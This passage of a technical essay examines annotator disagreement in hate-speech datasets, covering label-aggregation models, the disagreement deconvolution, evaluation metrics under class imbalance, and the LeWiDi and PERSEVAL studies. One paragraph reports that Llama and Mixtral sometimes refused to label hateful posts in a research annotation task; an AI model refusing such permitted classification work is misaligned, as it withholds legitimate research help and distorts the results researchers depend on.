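| Views split, annotator in the majority | 14.6% | 23.5% |
| Views split, annotator in the minority | 14.6% | 76.5% |

When three annotators' stable views on a post are split, the majority vote misstates the average annotator's view 41.2 per cent of the time. The vote is less accurate than individual labels even for the two annotators in the majority, because a single mistake by either of them can make the dissenter's view win. Across all posts, the vote is more accurate than individual labels if stable views split on fewer than about a quarter of them.

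The number of disputed posts in a dataset doesn't show how much of the disagreement comes from differences of opinion and how much from error. Three people with identical views and this error rate would give three identical labels only 62.5 per cent of the time, so more than a third of posts would look disputed.

The gap between annotators' self-consistency and their agreement with each other is more informative. If two annotators hold opposite views on a share d of posts and self-consistency is A, they agree with probability A − d(2A − 1). For the offensive tweets, 0.683 = 0.744 − 0.488d, so d is about 0.125. A panel of three would then hold split views on about 19 per cent of posts, and voting would do slightly better, even though the researchers had picked tweets that people disagreed about. This is a rough estimate from 16 people and 50 tweets, and it gives a misstated minority view the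 same weight as any other error. Someone who cares mainly about the outvoted annotators would still reject the vote.

The tweets about Brexit are a clearer case of differing views. Three of the six annotators were Muslim immigrants in the United Kingdom, and the other three were a control group. Leonardelli and colleagues report that whenever the two groups split completely, the immigrants had labelled the tweet hateful and the control group had not. If all six had shared the same views and erred at the rate above, each group would have been the one to label the tweet hateful in about two complete splits among the 1,120 tweets. The competition's organisers broke ties at random, so chance decided whether the targeted group's view was treated as correct on these tweets.

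A model of individual annotators doesn't have to reproduce their random slips, which have no pattern to learn, but the slips make each person's habits harder to detect. These label flips multiply every difference in labelling rates by 2q − 1, or 0.71 here, so the model needs at least twice as many labels from each person to find the same habit. This is a serious problem for annotator heads, which already perform poorly on sparse data, as they did on GoEmotions.

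### Models that assume one true label

Dataset builders often try to find bad annotators from their labels. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025), which claims in its subtitle that spam filtering distorts label distributions, lists several signals these methods use, including suspicious sequences of answers and low agreement with other raters. But annotators with unusual opinions also have low agreement with other raters.

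Dawid and Skene's method from 1979 doesn't exclude anyone. It assumes that each post i has one true label z_i, which nobody observes, and that annotator j has error rates a_j for each true label. Xu and Jurgens write the quantity to maximise as

Σ_i log Σ_z p(z_i = z) Π_j p(y_ij | z_i = z, a_j).

The inner sum covers every possible true label, and the product covers the post's annotators. A program starts with a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote, and estimates each annotator's error rates from it. It then uses those rates to improve the guess and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing.

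In the invented matrix, A and B called post 1 hateful and D did not. Suppose the program has estimated that A and B are each right 70 per cent of the time and D 95 per cent, and that both true labels are equally common. The probability of getting these three labels is 0.70 × 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.0245 if the post is hateful and 0.30 × 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.0855 if it isn't. The probability that the post is hateful is then 0.0245/0.11, or 22 per cent, even though the majority label is "hateful".

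Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, had a particular kind of bad label in mind, from workers who answer carelessly to maximise their pay. In their model an annotator either gives the true label or "spams". If θ_j is the probability that annotator j isn't spamming and ξ_j(y) is how often j picks label y when spamming, then

p(y_ij = y | z_i) = θ_j × [y = z_i] + (1 − θ_j) × ξ_j(y),

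where the square bracket is 1 if the label is the true one and 0 otherwise. The likelihood of a whole dataset multiplies these terms over annotators and sums over the possible true labels, as in the Dawid–Skene formula.

MACE can give an annotator's "hateful" and "not hateful" labels different weights depending on how they spam, whereas a majority vote weights both equally. Suppose someone tries on 70 per cent of posts, which MACE assumes they label correctly, and otherwise clicks "not hateful" nine times in ten. They label a hateful post "hateful" with probability 0.73 and a harmless one with probability 0.03. Their "hateful" label is strong evidence because they are 24 times as likely to give it to a hateful post as to a harmless one. Their "not hateful" label is weaker evidence because they are only 3.6 times as likely to give it to a harmless post as to a hateful one.

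Hovy and colleagues report considerable improvements over standard baselines in recovering correct labels. But both models assume that each post has one true label, so neither can represent an annotator who reliably disagrees with the others. An annotator who labels every use of a slur hateful, when most others don't, gets a high estimated error rate. The model then gives their "hateful" labels less weight on every post, so they have less influence than they would in a simple vote.

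### Allowing groups to differ

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) changes this assumption by giving each post a separate true label for each group of annotators. The model otherwise resembles MACE. In the model, an annotator who isn't spamming gives their own group's label, so when several members of a group dissent in the same way, the model can treat their dissent as opinion.

Ivey and colleagues first tested NUTMEG on simulated data, where they knew the right answers. They created 150 annotators, 20 per cent of them in a minority group, and 500 posts with five labels each. As the groups' views diverged, the older methods became less accurate about the minority's view, while NUTMEG recovered most of the labels for both groups. Its estimates of how often each annotator was trying correlated at 0.81 with the real values, compared with 0.58 for MACE.

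Recovering a minority's view takes many more labels per post when the minority is small. Five labels per post were enough to recover it with 92 per cent accuracy when 30 per cent of the annotators belonged to the minority, but more than 15 were needed when 10 per cent did. With five labels per post and a 10 per cent minority, 59 per cent of posts have no label from the minority.

The researchers then used real ratings of offensive comments and of politeness in emails. They ran NUTMEG separately for gender, age, race and education, and trained a model with one head per group on the cleaned labels. They compared the model's predictions with the raw label distributions of annotators who were not in the training data. On politeness, the model did better than models trained on majority labels, MACE labels or every individual label. On offensiveness, none of the methods differed significantly.

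Ivey and colleagues take the offensiveness result to mean that views didn't vary systematically between the groups. They read the comments and found most of them highly subjective. For example, some annotators might find an encouraging remark offensive because it contains vulgar language. Their interpretation fits the earlier evidence that demographics explain little of the variation in individual labels. NUTMEG's main weakness for this purpose is that it treats an annotator's opinion as spam whenever it differs from the rest of their group's. Grouping people by how they label might help, but Ivey and colleagues didn't test that.

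### The disagreement deconvolution

*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that uses repeated labels and needs no assumption about groups. It defines an annotator's primary label as the one they would give most often if they labelled the same post many times. The method estimates the distribution of primary labels on each post, then scores a classifier against those labels.

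Their main example is a toxicity dataset from Jigsaw, a Google unit, with 1.8 million comments and between 4 and 10 annotators for each. It includes 100,696 repeated labels. The calculation has four steps:

1. **Estimate how often labels flip.** If people contradict themselves at rate r, the probability that a label differs from the primary one is p_flip = (1 − √(1 − 2r))/2. This is the earlier arithmetic with p_flip = 1 − q. Too few people labelled each comment twice to do this comment by comment, so the researchers pooled comments with similar votes. Where between 55 and 60 per cent had voted "toxic", r was 0.291 and p_flip 0.176.
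2. **Remove the flips from the vote.** With two labels, the share of annotators whose primary label is "toxic" is (p − p_flip)/(1 − 2p_flip), where p is the observed share. For a vote of six to four, that is 0.424/0.648, or 65 per cent, leaving 35 per cent for "non-toxic".
3. **Draw new test labels.** The program draws ten labels for each comment from the adjusted distribution.
4. **Score the classifier** on the new labels with any ordinary measure.

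For the six-to-four vote, the paper reports 54 per cent toxic, 28 per cent non-toxic and 18 per cent non-primary. These figures agree with the calculation above, but they are shares of labels rather than of people. Of the annotators, 65 per cent consider the comment toxic, and 82 per cent of their labels mark it as toxic, which gives 54 per cent.

Gordon and colleagues applied this to a hypothetical classifier that always outputs the majority label and so gets a perfect score on a standard test.

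| Test labels | AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| All individual labels | 0.697 | 0.710 | 0.413 |
| Estimated primary labels | 0.734 | 0.774 | 0.494 |

A real classifier's AUC fell from 0.973 on majority labels to 0.726 on the estimated primary labels. A model that predicts the same label for every annotator can hardly improve on that, since the imaginary classifier reached only 0.734, but this limit doesn't apply to a model that predicts each annotator's label separately.

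The adjustment recovered between 12 and 22 per cent of the performance the imaginary classifier lost when individual labels replaced majority labels. That suggests most of the disagreement is stable, whereas the self-consistency figures for the offensive tweets suggested the opposite. The two calculations aren't directly comparable, but the adjustment probably also removes too little noise. Gordon and colleagues checked it on 2,662 cases in which someone had labelled the same comment at least three times, using that person's most frequent label as the primary one. The adjustment moved accuracy only 27 per cent of the way towards its value on these primary labels, and AUC only 36 per cent.

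The method can also miss a real minority opinion. If one annotator in ten calls a comment toxic and the pooled flip rate is 0.12, the formula gives a negative share, which the program sets to zero. This happens even if those annotators would give the same answer every time, because the method applies the same flip rate to everyone in the pool.

For datasets without repeated labels, Gordon and colleagues estimate flips from the errors of a recommendation algorithm that predicts each person's labels from those of similar people. They acknowledge that this works poorly for stable opinions that few others share. On a dataset of adult web pages, the method estimated an average flip rate of 0.226, compared with 0.054 from actual repeats. Even with repeats, the deconvolution adjusts the label distribution for each comment without identifying which labels were wrong, so it can correct a test but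 can't clean the training data for an annotator head.

### Annotators who disagree with the others

Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, looked at which annotators existing methods predict badly. They ran 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets. The algorithms included annotator heads on five encoders, recommendation methods and simple averages. The datasets cover hate speech (including the Gab Hate Corpus), politeness, emotion and other subjects.

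They computed two measures for every annotator: a disagreement score, which is the share of a text's other annotators who gave a different label, averaged over the texts the person labelled, and sparsity, which is the share of texts the person hadn't labelled. They then used a regression to estimate how each measure was related to the squared prediction error, comparing annotators only within the same dataset and algorithm. The error is a fraction of the squared rating range, so an increase of 0.01 on a yes-or-no task means one more wrong answer in 100.

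| An increase of one standard deviation in | Change in error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement with others | +0.025 | 0.016 to 0.033 |
| Sparsity | +0.001 | −0.001 to 0.003 |

Predictions were worse for annotators who disagreed more with others, and leaving out any one family of algorithms didn't change this. Sparsity had no significant effect (p = 0.158).

The sparsity result is surprising given the trouble annotator heads had with small amounts of data, but it doesn't show that a head can learn as well from 50 labels as from 5,000. The regression averages over algorithms that differ greatly in how much data they need from each annotator, and some of the simple averages ignore who the annotator is. It also gives more weight to people with more test labels, who tend to have more training labels too. Nobody tested the effect of removing labels, so the result could mask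 a benefit of more data if, for example, the annotators who labeled the most were also the most careless.

The disagreement result suggests that modelling individuals may not be enough to protect minority views, because the models are worst at predicting the annotators whom a majority vote overrules. Some of this is unavoidable, since what a model learns from other annotators helps least with someone who differs from them. The study doesn't report whether annotator-specific models narrow the gap between these annotators and the rest, compared with a model that gives a single answer for everyone. Mokhberian and colleagues found that annotator-specific heads did narrow it on offensive and toxic tweets.

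A disagreement score also doesn't distinguish an unusual opinion from carelessness. Suppose most annotators always agree, and V and W each differ from them on 15 per cent of posts. V holds a different opinion about insults to one group and labels those posts consistently. W shares the majority's views but presses the wrong key at random. V and W have the same disagreement score, but a good enough model could predict all of V's labels and only 85 per cent of W's. A high error on V's labels is therefore a failure of the model, while a high error on W's reflects random mistakes in the data.

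Having the same person label the same text more than once would separate difference of opinion from error. But when the researchers merged duplicate texts, they kept one label at random wherever the labels conflicted, which removed the cases where a person had contradicted themselves. Lowmanstone and colleagues say they rely on the datasets' creators to ensure that the labels reflect what annotators really thought. Measuring the overlap in highlighted words on HateXplain was an attempt to check this without repeated labels, but it had its own problems.

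They also suggest that dataset creators who want accurate models should write guidelines that increase agreement. Such guidelines would probably raise the scores, but they can remove opinions as well as mistakes, so whether they improve the data depends on what the labels are for.

### Guidelines that ask for an opinion or set a rule

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* that dataset creators should choose between descriptive and prescriptive guidelines before anyone labels a post. They tested the difference by giving the same 200 tweets to three groups of 20 people.

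| Guidelines | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive: "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive: do the criteria for hate speech apply, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| The prescriptive question with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Agreement rose only when annotators received the detailed guidelines. A short definition made no difference, and annotators who received one disagreed about much the same posts as those who gave their personal opinion. If a dataset's guidelines are only a few sentences long, its labels therefore probably reflect annotators' opinions, whatever its creators intended.

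The detailed guidelines must also have made annotators more consistent with themselves. If slips are independent, annotators can't on average agree with each other more often than with themselves, so self-consistency in the prescriptive group was at least about 94 per cent. Much of the inconsistency in the other experiments may therefore come from annotators having no firm rule to apply, rather than from inattention.

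Röttger and colleagues take the low agreement in the descriptive group, 73.9 per cent, as a sign of varied beliefs, which is likely part of the explanation. But that figure is also close to the rate at which hate speech annotators in the earlier study agreed with themselves. Nobody in this experiment labelled a tweet twice, so it can't show how much of the disagreement would persist if they did. The researchers acknowledge that disagreement under descriptive guidelines may reflect either beliefs or error.

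Under prescriptive guidelines, disagreement means that someone misapplied the rule or that the rule was unclear. It then makes sense to assume that each post has one correct label and to estimate it with voting, Dawid–Skene or MACE. A model of each annotator would mostly learn who misreads the policy. Platforms that want a classifier to enforce their own rules are usually in this situation. Prescriptive guidelines still require judgement, because no guidelines cover every post and someone has to decide whose idea of hate speech to write down.

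Labels alone don't show whether an annotator broke a rule or the rule had a gap. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record which guidelines they applied to each post along with the label, information that is normally lost. If two people cite the same rule but choose different labels, the rule is probably unclear or someone made a mistake. If they cite different rules, those rules conflict, and the guideline writers need to resolve the conflict.

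Creators of descriptive datasets could ask each annotator to relabel some posts, including disputed ones, after a few weeks. If an annotator labeled 200 posts twice, the standard error of that person's self-consistency would be about three percentage points, small enough to tell V from W.

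## Measuring performance when harmful posts are rare

Most annotators call most posts harmless, so a model can match nearly all their labels without detecting any harmful posts. Its apparent performance therefore depends on which score its developers report and how they average that score over classes and annotators.

### Two models with the same accuracy

Suppose a test set has 1,000 individual labels, 50 of them "hateful". One model never outputs "hateful". Another outputs it 60 times, with 30 hits and 30 false alarms, and misses the other 20 hateful labels. Each model gets 950 labels right, so both are 95 per cent accurate.

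| Measure | Model that never flags | Model that flags 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Sensitivity | 0 | 0.60 |
| Specificity | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| F1, "hateful" | 0 | 0.55 |
| F1, "not hateful" | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Macro F1 | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Micro F1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Sensitivity is another name for recall on the harmful class, here 30/50. Specificity is the share of "not hateful" labels that the model gets right, here 920/950. The F1 of either class follows directly from the counts:

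F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses).

For "hateful", F1 is 60/110, or 0.55. For "not hateful", the 920 correctly predicted harmless labels count as hits, and the false alarms and misses swap places, so F1 is 1,840/1,890, or 0.97.

Macro F1 is the plain average of the two classes' F1 scores. Weighted F1 weights each class's score by its number of labels, so the harmful class gets only 5 per cent of the weight. Micro F1 adds up the hits, false alarms and misses of both classes before dividing. Every mistake is a miss for one class and a false alarm for the other, so micro F1 equals accuracy when each item has exactly one label.

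The two models differ by 27 points in macro F1 but by less than three in weighted F1. Even so, the useless model has a macro F1 of nearly 0.5. If a share m of the labels is harmless, and m is at least one half, a model that never flags anything has a macro F1 of m/(1 + m), which is always between a third and a half. A macro F1 just under 0.5 can therefore be a sign that a model flags almost nothing. Two of the baselines on the Gab Hate Corpus had scores like this.

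### How the harmful rate changes F1

A model that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision of p, the share of labels that are harmful, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p). The middle column below gives this score for several values of p. The last column gives the F1 of the better model above, with its sensitivity and specificity held fixed.

| Harmful rate (p) | F1 of flagging everything | F1 of the better model |
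|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 20% | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.74 |

The same detector scores anywhere from 0.25 to 0.74, depending on what share of the posts are harmful. When half are harmful, it scores only seven points higher than a model that makes predictions without using the post.

Majority voting also changes the harmful rate, which is another reason F1 on majority labels isn't comparable with F1 on individual labels. In the panel-of-three calculation, where 10 per cent of the pool objected to a phrase, the majority label was "harmful" for 2.8 per cent of the posts. Flagging every post would give an F1 of 0.18 against the individual labels and 0.05 against the majority labels.

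F1 depends on how often an annotator labels posts hateful, which complicates comparisons between annotators. If a strict annotator calls 40 per cent of posts hateful and a lenient one 4 per cent, a model that flags every post gets an F1 of 0.57 on the strict annotator's labels and 0.08 on the lenient annotator's. A lower F1 for the lenient annotator doesn't necessarily mean that the model has learned less about that person.

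Dataset builders who collect posts by searching for slurs raise the share of harmful posts in the test set. A classifier's precision on an ordinary sample of posts will then be lower than the published figure, even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

### Averaging over labels or over annotators

With individual labels, unlike majority labels, researchers can either pool all the labels and calculate one F1, or calculate an F1 for each annotator and average them. In this invented example, annotator J labels many posts and annotator K labels few. The counts are hits, misses and false alarms.

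| | Labels | "Hateful" labels | Model 1, counts | Model 1, F1 | Model 2, counts | Model 2, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 900 | 90 | 72, 18, 18 | 0.80 | 63, 27, 27 | 0.70 |
| K | 100 | 10 | 2, 8, 2 | 0.29 | 7, 3, 3 | 0.70 |
| Pooled | 1,000 | 100 | 74, 26, 20 | 0.76 | 70, 30, 30 | 0.70 |
| Average of J and K | | | | 0.54 | | 0.70 |

Model 1 has the higher pooled score, but Model 2 has the higher average. The pooled score measures performance on a randomly chosen label, which probably comes from J, while the average measures performance for a randomly chosen person. A researcher who wants to know whether a model serves annotators equally well needs the average, or preferably both rows. Mokhberian and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in their experiments with annotator heads.

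Per-annotator F1 is unreliable for annotators who label few posts as harmful. If K had called nothing hateful and the model correctly flagged nothing, the formula would give 0/0, and the scoring program would have to substitute a number. Substituting 0 would give a perfect prediction the worst possible score. A value of 1 avoids this, but a single false alarm would then lower the score from 1 to 0.

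Annotators with no "hateful" labels are not rare in crowdsourced data. *PERSEVAL* (Lo, Casola and colleagues, 2025) used a version of the Measuring Hate Speech dataset in which 7,912 annotators gave 135,556 labels, about 17 each. If each label independently had a 10 per cent chance of being "hateful", 17 per cent of annotators with that many labels would have no "hateful" label. With a 5 per cent chance, 42 per cent would have none.

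Researchers could exclude annotators who labelled fewer than some minimum number of posts as harmful, such as ten, but that would mostly remove lenient annotators and people who labelled few posts. Specificity is still defined for these annotators, and it shows how often the model predicts "harmful" for posts they labelled harmless.

### Scoring a predicted distribution

When a model predicts the share of annotators who chose each label, researchers most often score it by cross-entropy, which is also what soft-label training minimises. Cross-entropy has three faults as a score.

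Cross-entropy can penalise errors of the same size differently. Suppose 80 per cent of a post's annotators chose "hateful". Predictions of 0.61 and 0.99 are both off by 0.19, but their cross-entropies are 0.58 and 0.93. Even a perfect prediction scores 0.50 on this post, compared with 0 on a unanimous one, so the lowest achievable score is higher for a dataset with more disagreement. Finally, cross-entropy is infinite if a model gives a probability of zero to a label that someone chose. The scoring program must replace the zero with a small number, and the choice of number affects the score.

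Several alternatives measure distance more directly. With p_ic as the share of post i's annotators who chose label c and q_ic as the prediction, the Manhattan distance is

MD = (1/N) Σ_i Σ_c |q_ic − p_ic|.

With two labels, each difference counts twice, once per label. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) reports this measure together with a soft Brier score, which squares the differences and so gives more weight to large errors.

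Kurniawan and colleagues borrowed another approach from remote sensing, where one patch of a satellite image can be part water and part land. They take the smaller of p and q for each label as the overlap. If 60 per cent of annotators said "hateful" and the model predicts 0.5, the overlaps are 0.5 for "hateful" and 0.4 for "not hateful", so the model has got 90 per cent of the judgements right. Soft accuracy averages this over posts. Soft macro F1 calculates a score for each of the K labels before averaging:

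(1/K) Σ_c [2 Σ_i min(p_ic, q_ic) / Σ_i (p_ic + q_ic)].

When every share is 0 or 1, the two formulas give ordinary accuracy and macro F1. Soft accuracy equals 1 minus half the Manhattan distance when each post's shares add up to 1, so the two measures always rank models in the same order.

These measures can disagree sharply when harm is rare. Suppose every annotator considers 900 of 1,000 posts harmless, and 60 per cent of annotators call each of the remaining 100 hateful. One model predicts a 0.01 probability of a hateful label for every post. Another predicts 0.5 for the 100 disputed posts and 0.1 for the rest.

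| Measure | Better if | Timid model | Alert model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | lower | 0.286 | 0.164 |
| Soft Brier score | lower | 0.070 | 0.020 |
| Manhattan distance | lower | 0.136 | 0.200 |
| Soft accuracy | higher | 0.932 | 0.900 |
| Soft macro F1 | higher | 0.497 | 0.722 |

The alert model found every disputed post but scores worse than the timid model on Manhattan distance and soft accuracy, because its small errors on 900 harmless posts add up to more than the timid model's large errors on 100. Soft macro F1, which Kurniawan and colleagues proposed partly to handle unbalanced classes, separates the two models most clearly.

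They also compared soft accuracy with a score based on Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence. The two scores are usually highly correlated, above 0.9 on simulated data. But if annotators split evenly and a model predicts 0.2 and 0.8, soft accuracy is 0.7 while the divergence-based score is above 0.9, which could be mistaken for a nearly perfect prediction. Of the measures they compared, a soft measure based on overlap, as soft accuracy is, agreed best with human preferences, though they call the correlation modest.

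*Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) points out that a model can also do well on disputed posts by always predicting about 0.5, because the annotators' shares on those posts are close to 0.5. In the example, such a model would match the alert model's distance of 0.2 on the disputed posts but have a distance of 1.0 on the harmless ones. The study therefore also uses a rank correlation to measure whether a model is most uncertain about the posts that divide the annotators most.

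### Scoring individual labels by error rate

For individual labels, the organisers of LeWiDi-2025 used an average error rate. If t_ij is the label that annotator j gave to post i, p_ij the predicted label and a_i the number of annotators, it is

AER = (1/N) Σ_i (1/a_i) Σ_j |t_ij − p_ij|.

This error rate is the share of a post's annotators whose labels the model predicts incorrectly, averaged over posts. A post with two annotators therefore counts as much as one with 21, and the competition's irony data includes both.

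With two labels, the error rate is one minus accuracy, so it has the same main weakness. In the first example of this section, a model that never flags anything has an error rate of only 0.05 if every post has the same number of annotators. Leonardelli and colleagues report that a baseline that always chose the most frequent label came fifth overall in the competition's task of predicting individual annotators' labels. It finished ahead of five teams, although three of them had skipped at least one dataset.

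### How the 2023 competition scored harmful content

The 2023 edition of LeWiDi covered hate speech, misogyny, abuse and offensiveness. About thirty teams took part, and they had to predict the distribution of labels, not each annotator's label. The organisers ranked the systems by cross-entropy and reported F1 only as extra information, because they didn't want to assume that each post has a true label.

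The results on conversations with chatbots illustrate how far the two scores can diverge:

| System | Cross-entropy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Duxy (first place) | 0.185 | 94.2 |
| Nitrogen_pump | 0.419 | 74.1 |
| MaChAmp | 0.474 | 93.2 |
| Always "not abusive", with certainty | 3.484 | 74.1 |

Nitrogen_pump has the same F1 as the constant baseline, 74.09, so it almost certainly also labelled every conversation "not abusive". It still scores better on cross-entropy than MaChAmp, which labelled most conversations correctly but was probably too confident when it was wrong. Leonardelli and colleagues conclude that cross-entropy suits data with disagreement better than F1 does. That may be true for evaluating a system's probabilities, but a platform that chose between these two systems by cross-entropy alone would pick Nitrogen_pump, which appears to detect no abuse.

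The F1 scores in the organisers' overall table are labelled micro F1 but appear to be weighted F1. The constant baseline always chooses the more common of the two labels, which should give a micro F1 of at least 50, but it scores 41.7 on the Arabic misogyny data. Weighted F1 would explain this score. If the more common label covers a share m of the posts, the baseline's weighted F1 is 2m²/(1 + m), which equals 0.417 when m is about 57 per cent. The baseline's scores on the other three datasets also fit this formula, with plausible values of m between 67 and 89 per cent. If the scores are weighted F1, they mostly reflect performance on harmless posts.

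Cross-entropies were higher on the misogyny data than on the Brexit tweets, and the organisers attributed this to greater disagreement among the annotators. A rough calculation suggests that disagreement accounts for little more than a third of the gap at most, so the misogyny tweets must also have been harder to predict for other reasons. Three people labelled each misogyny tweet, and they split two to one on 35 per cent of them. A perfect prediction would have a cross-entropy of 0.64 on those tweets and 0.22 overall. The six Brexit annotators split on 31 per cent of tweets, which puts the lowest possible score between 0.14 and 0.21, depending on how the votes fell. The lowest possible scores on the two datasets therefore differ by at most 0.08, whereas the best systems' scores, 0.469 on misogyny and 0.235 on Brexit, differ by 0.23.

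The organisers also analysed how the 14 best systems performed at different levels of annotator agreement. On posts where each label got between 40 and 60 per cent of the annotators' votes, the systems were wrong 46 per cent of the time, almost as often as a coin toss. Some of these errors were unavoidable because the organisers had settled ties at random.

The results on clear cases are more worrying, because the systems did much worse on harmful posts than on harmless ones. The organisers sorted posts into five bins by the share of annotators who chose each label. The systems predicted the right bin for 84 per cent of the posts that at least 80 per cent of annotators considered harmless, but for only 45 per cent of those that at least 80 per cent considered harmful. An average over all posts hides this gap because few posts are clearly harmful.

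### Weighting mistakes by the size of the vote

Researchers can also give mistakes on close votes less weight, as Kang and Mussmann did for toxic comments. They set a comment's weight to the absolute value of log[(y + 1)/(n + 1)], where y and n are the numbers of votes for and against "toxic". A ten-to-zero vote has a weight of 2.40 and a six-to-four vote has a weight of 0.34, so one mistake on a comment with a ten-to-zero vote counts as much as about seven mistakes on comments with six-to-four votes.

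Giving less weight to errors on close votes makes sense if a close vote means that either answer is defensible. But on Kang and Mussmann's toxicity data, the weighted error had almost no rank correlation (0.02) with F2, a version of F1 that gives recall more weight than precision. The rarer class tends to have closer votes, so the weighting discounts many of the mistakes on toxic comments. Kang and Mussmann warn that someone could use the label "low-cost" to excuse poor performance on posts that affect marginalised groups.

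### Does the best annotator model depend on the metric?

Sarumi, Welch and Braun (2025), in *NLP-ResTeam at LeWiDi-2025*, tested this directly. They trained the same network with five different representations of the annotator, on the four datasets of the 2025 competition. One representation was a token for the annotator's ID, another a token for their demographics, and a third an average of the texts to which they had given a certain label. The other two combined these. On the sarcasm data, a different version came first on each measure:

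| What the model knows about the annotator | Distance from real ratings (lower is better) | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 0.228 | 23.1 | 67.2 |
| Demographics | 0.232 | 23.4 | 66.4 |
| Past labels | 0.229 | 23.2 | 64.9 |
| ID and past labels | 0.227 | 23.8 | 65.2 |
| Demographics and past labels | 0.226 | 23.4 | 65.4 |

Sarumi and colleagues conclude that the best model depends heavily on the metric. The choice of metric can change which model ranks best, as in the example of the timid and alert models, but the study's results are weak evidence of how often this matters in practice. The five models' distances are all within 0.006 of each other and their F1 scores within 0.7 points, and the study doesn't report how much each model's scores vary across repeated runs.

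On irony, the version with demographics and past labels had the highest F1 and AUC, as well as the lowest error rate on the development data (0.318). On the test data, it had the highest error rate of the five versions, at 0.353 against 0.322 for the best.

On the inference data, the version with past labels ranks best of the five by error rate (0.695, against 0.705 for the other four) but worst by F1 (69.5, against 70.5). This apparent reversal may be a misprint. The digits are identical, so the two tables probably contain the same quantity under two names.

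These datasets don't cover harmful content. I would expect larger reversals between error rate and F1 there, because a model can lower its error rate by flagging fewer posts when harmful labels are rare.

### PERSEVAL and unseen annotators

Most of these scores were measured on annotators who also supplied training labels. Lo and colleagues designed PERSEVAL, a framework and software library, to test models of individual judgement on people who are new to the model. It separates "annotators", who supply the training data, from "users", whose labels serve as the test. By default, no text appears in both the training and test data.

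PERSEVAL tests models with or without users' demographics. Without demographics, a model gets a user's ID and a few of their labels, either during training or afterwards. PERSEVAL reports F1 pooled over all labels and averaged separately over users, texts, and demographic groups.

The table gives a fine-tuned RoBERTa model's F1 scores for the harmful class on three harmful-content datasets. The training data for the model with IDs included a few of each user's labels.

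| Dataset | Pooled, text only | Pooled, demographics | Pooled, IDs | Per user, text only | Per user, demographics | Per user, IDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring Hate Speech | 68.8 | 69.1 | 69.2 | 64.2 | 64.0 | 64.3 |
| Brexit tweets, offensiveness | 56.7 | 55.8 | 51.2 | 51.9 | 52.4 | 48.4 |
| Tweets on three US topics, offensiveness | 66.5 | not available | 66.5 | 59.1 | not available | 59.7 |

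Information about the user hardly changed the score, except that user IDs clearly lowered it on the Brexit tweets, where the result depends on only six annotators. Demographics lowered the pooled score on that dataset and raised the per-user score, each by less than one point.

The per-user scores are lower than the pooled ones throughout. Part of the gap may come from unstable F1 scores rather than worse predictions, because people with few labels have more influence on the per-user average, and some of them will have few or no harmful labels.

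Lo and colleagues also ran a more lenient version, in which the training data may contain other people's labels for the test texts. IDs then raised pooled F1 on the US tweets from 66.7 to 68.1 and per-user F1 from 60.3 to 62.0. A platform has no such labels for a new post, so the default version is closer to real use.

They then prompted two language models with five of each user's labelled posts, chosen for their similarity to the new one. Compared with a prompt that contained no information about the user, the examples changed pooled F1 in opposite directions:

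| Dataset | Llama 3.1, no examples | Llama 3.1, examples | Mixtral, no examples | Mixtral, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring Hate Speech | 59.3 | 62.6 | 64.8 | 63.2 |
| Brexit tweets | 50.2 | 33.0 | 25.5 | 44.8 |
| Tweets on three US topics | 55.6 | 61.3 | 53.8 | 53.1 |

Refusals may have contributed to these swings. The models sometimes declined to answer, particularly on hate speech, and Lo and colleagues counted any unusable answer as an additional, incorrect label. A refusal on a harmful post therefore counts as a miss and lowers the F1 of the harmful class, while a refusal on a harmless post does not. A low score could mean that a model refused to label hateful posts rather than misjudged what the user would say. Researchers testing language models on such data should publish the refusal rate for each class.

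### What to report

These cases suggest a minimum for any study that predicts individual labels of harmful content:

- The harmful rate among the individual labels, among the majority labels and for each annotator. Without it, a reader can't tell whether an F1 of 0.6 is better than flagging everything.
- Precision, recall and F1 for each class, with the counts behind them. The higher F1 of annotator heads on the Gab data came with lower recall, and on HateXplain overall accuracy hardly moved while accuracy on disputed "offensive" posts nearly halved.
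- A pooled score and the spread of scores across annotators, including the worst-served quarter and the number of people for whom F1 is undefined. Model 1's pooled 0.76 hides K's 0.29.
- Separate scores for disputed and unanimous posts, since a model that always predicts 0.5 does well on the first and badly on the second. Where annotators labelled some posts twice, the disagreement deconvolution can help estimate how much of the error on disputed posts a better model could remove.
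- The scores of trivial models that never flag, always flag, or always give each annotator's most frequent label. For unseen annotators, a text-only model belongs in the same table.
- The results of several training runs, together with the uncertainty that comes from the size of the test set. With 50 harmful labels, a recall of 0.60 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.46 to 0.74, even if every run gives the same answer.

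## From predicted labels to a moderation decision

A model of individual annotators predicts many labels for a post, but a platform has to take one action. It can remove the post, leave it up, send it to a human moderator or hide it from some users. The platform needs a rule for choosing an action based on the predictions, and different rules can lead to opposite decisions from the same predictions.

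### One post under four rules

In a hypothetical example, a model predicts how ten annotators would label a post that jokes about a religious minority. Two of the annotators belong to that minority. The model predicts that both of them and one of the other eight would call the joke hateful.

| Rule | Predictions that count | Result |
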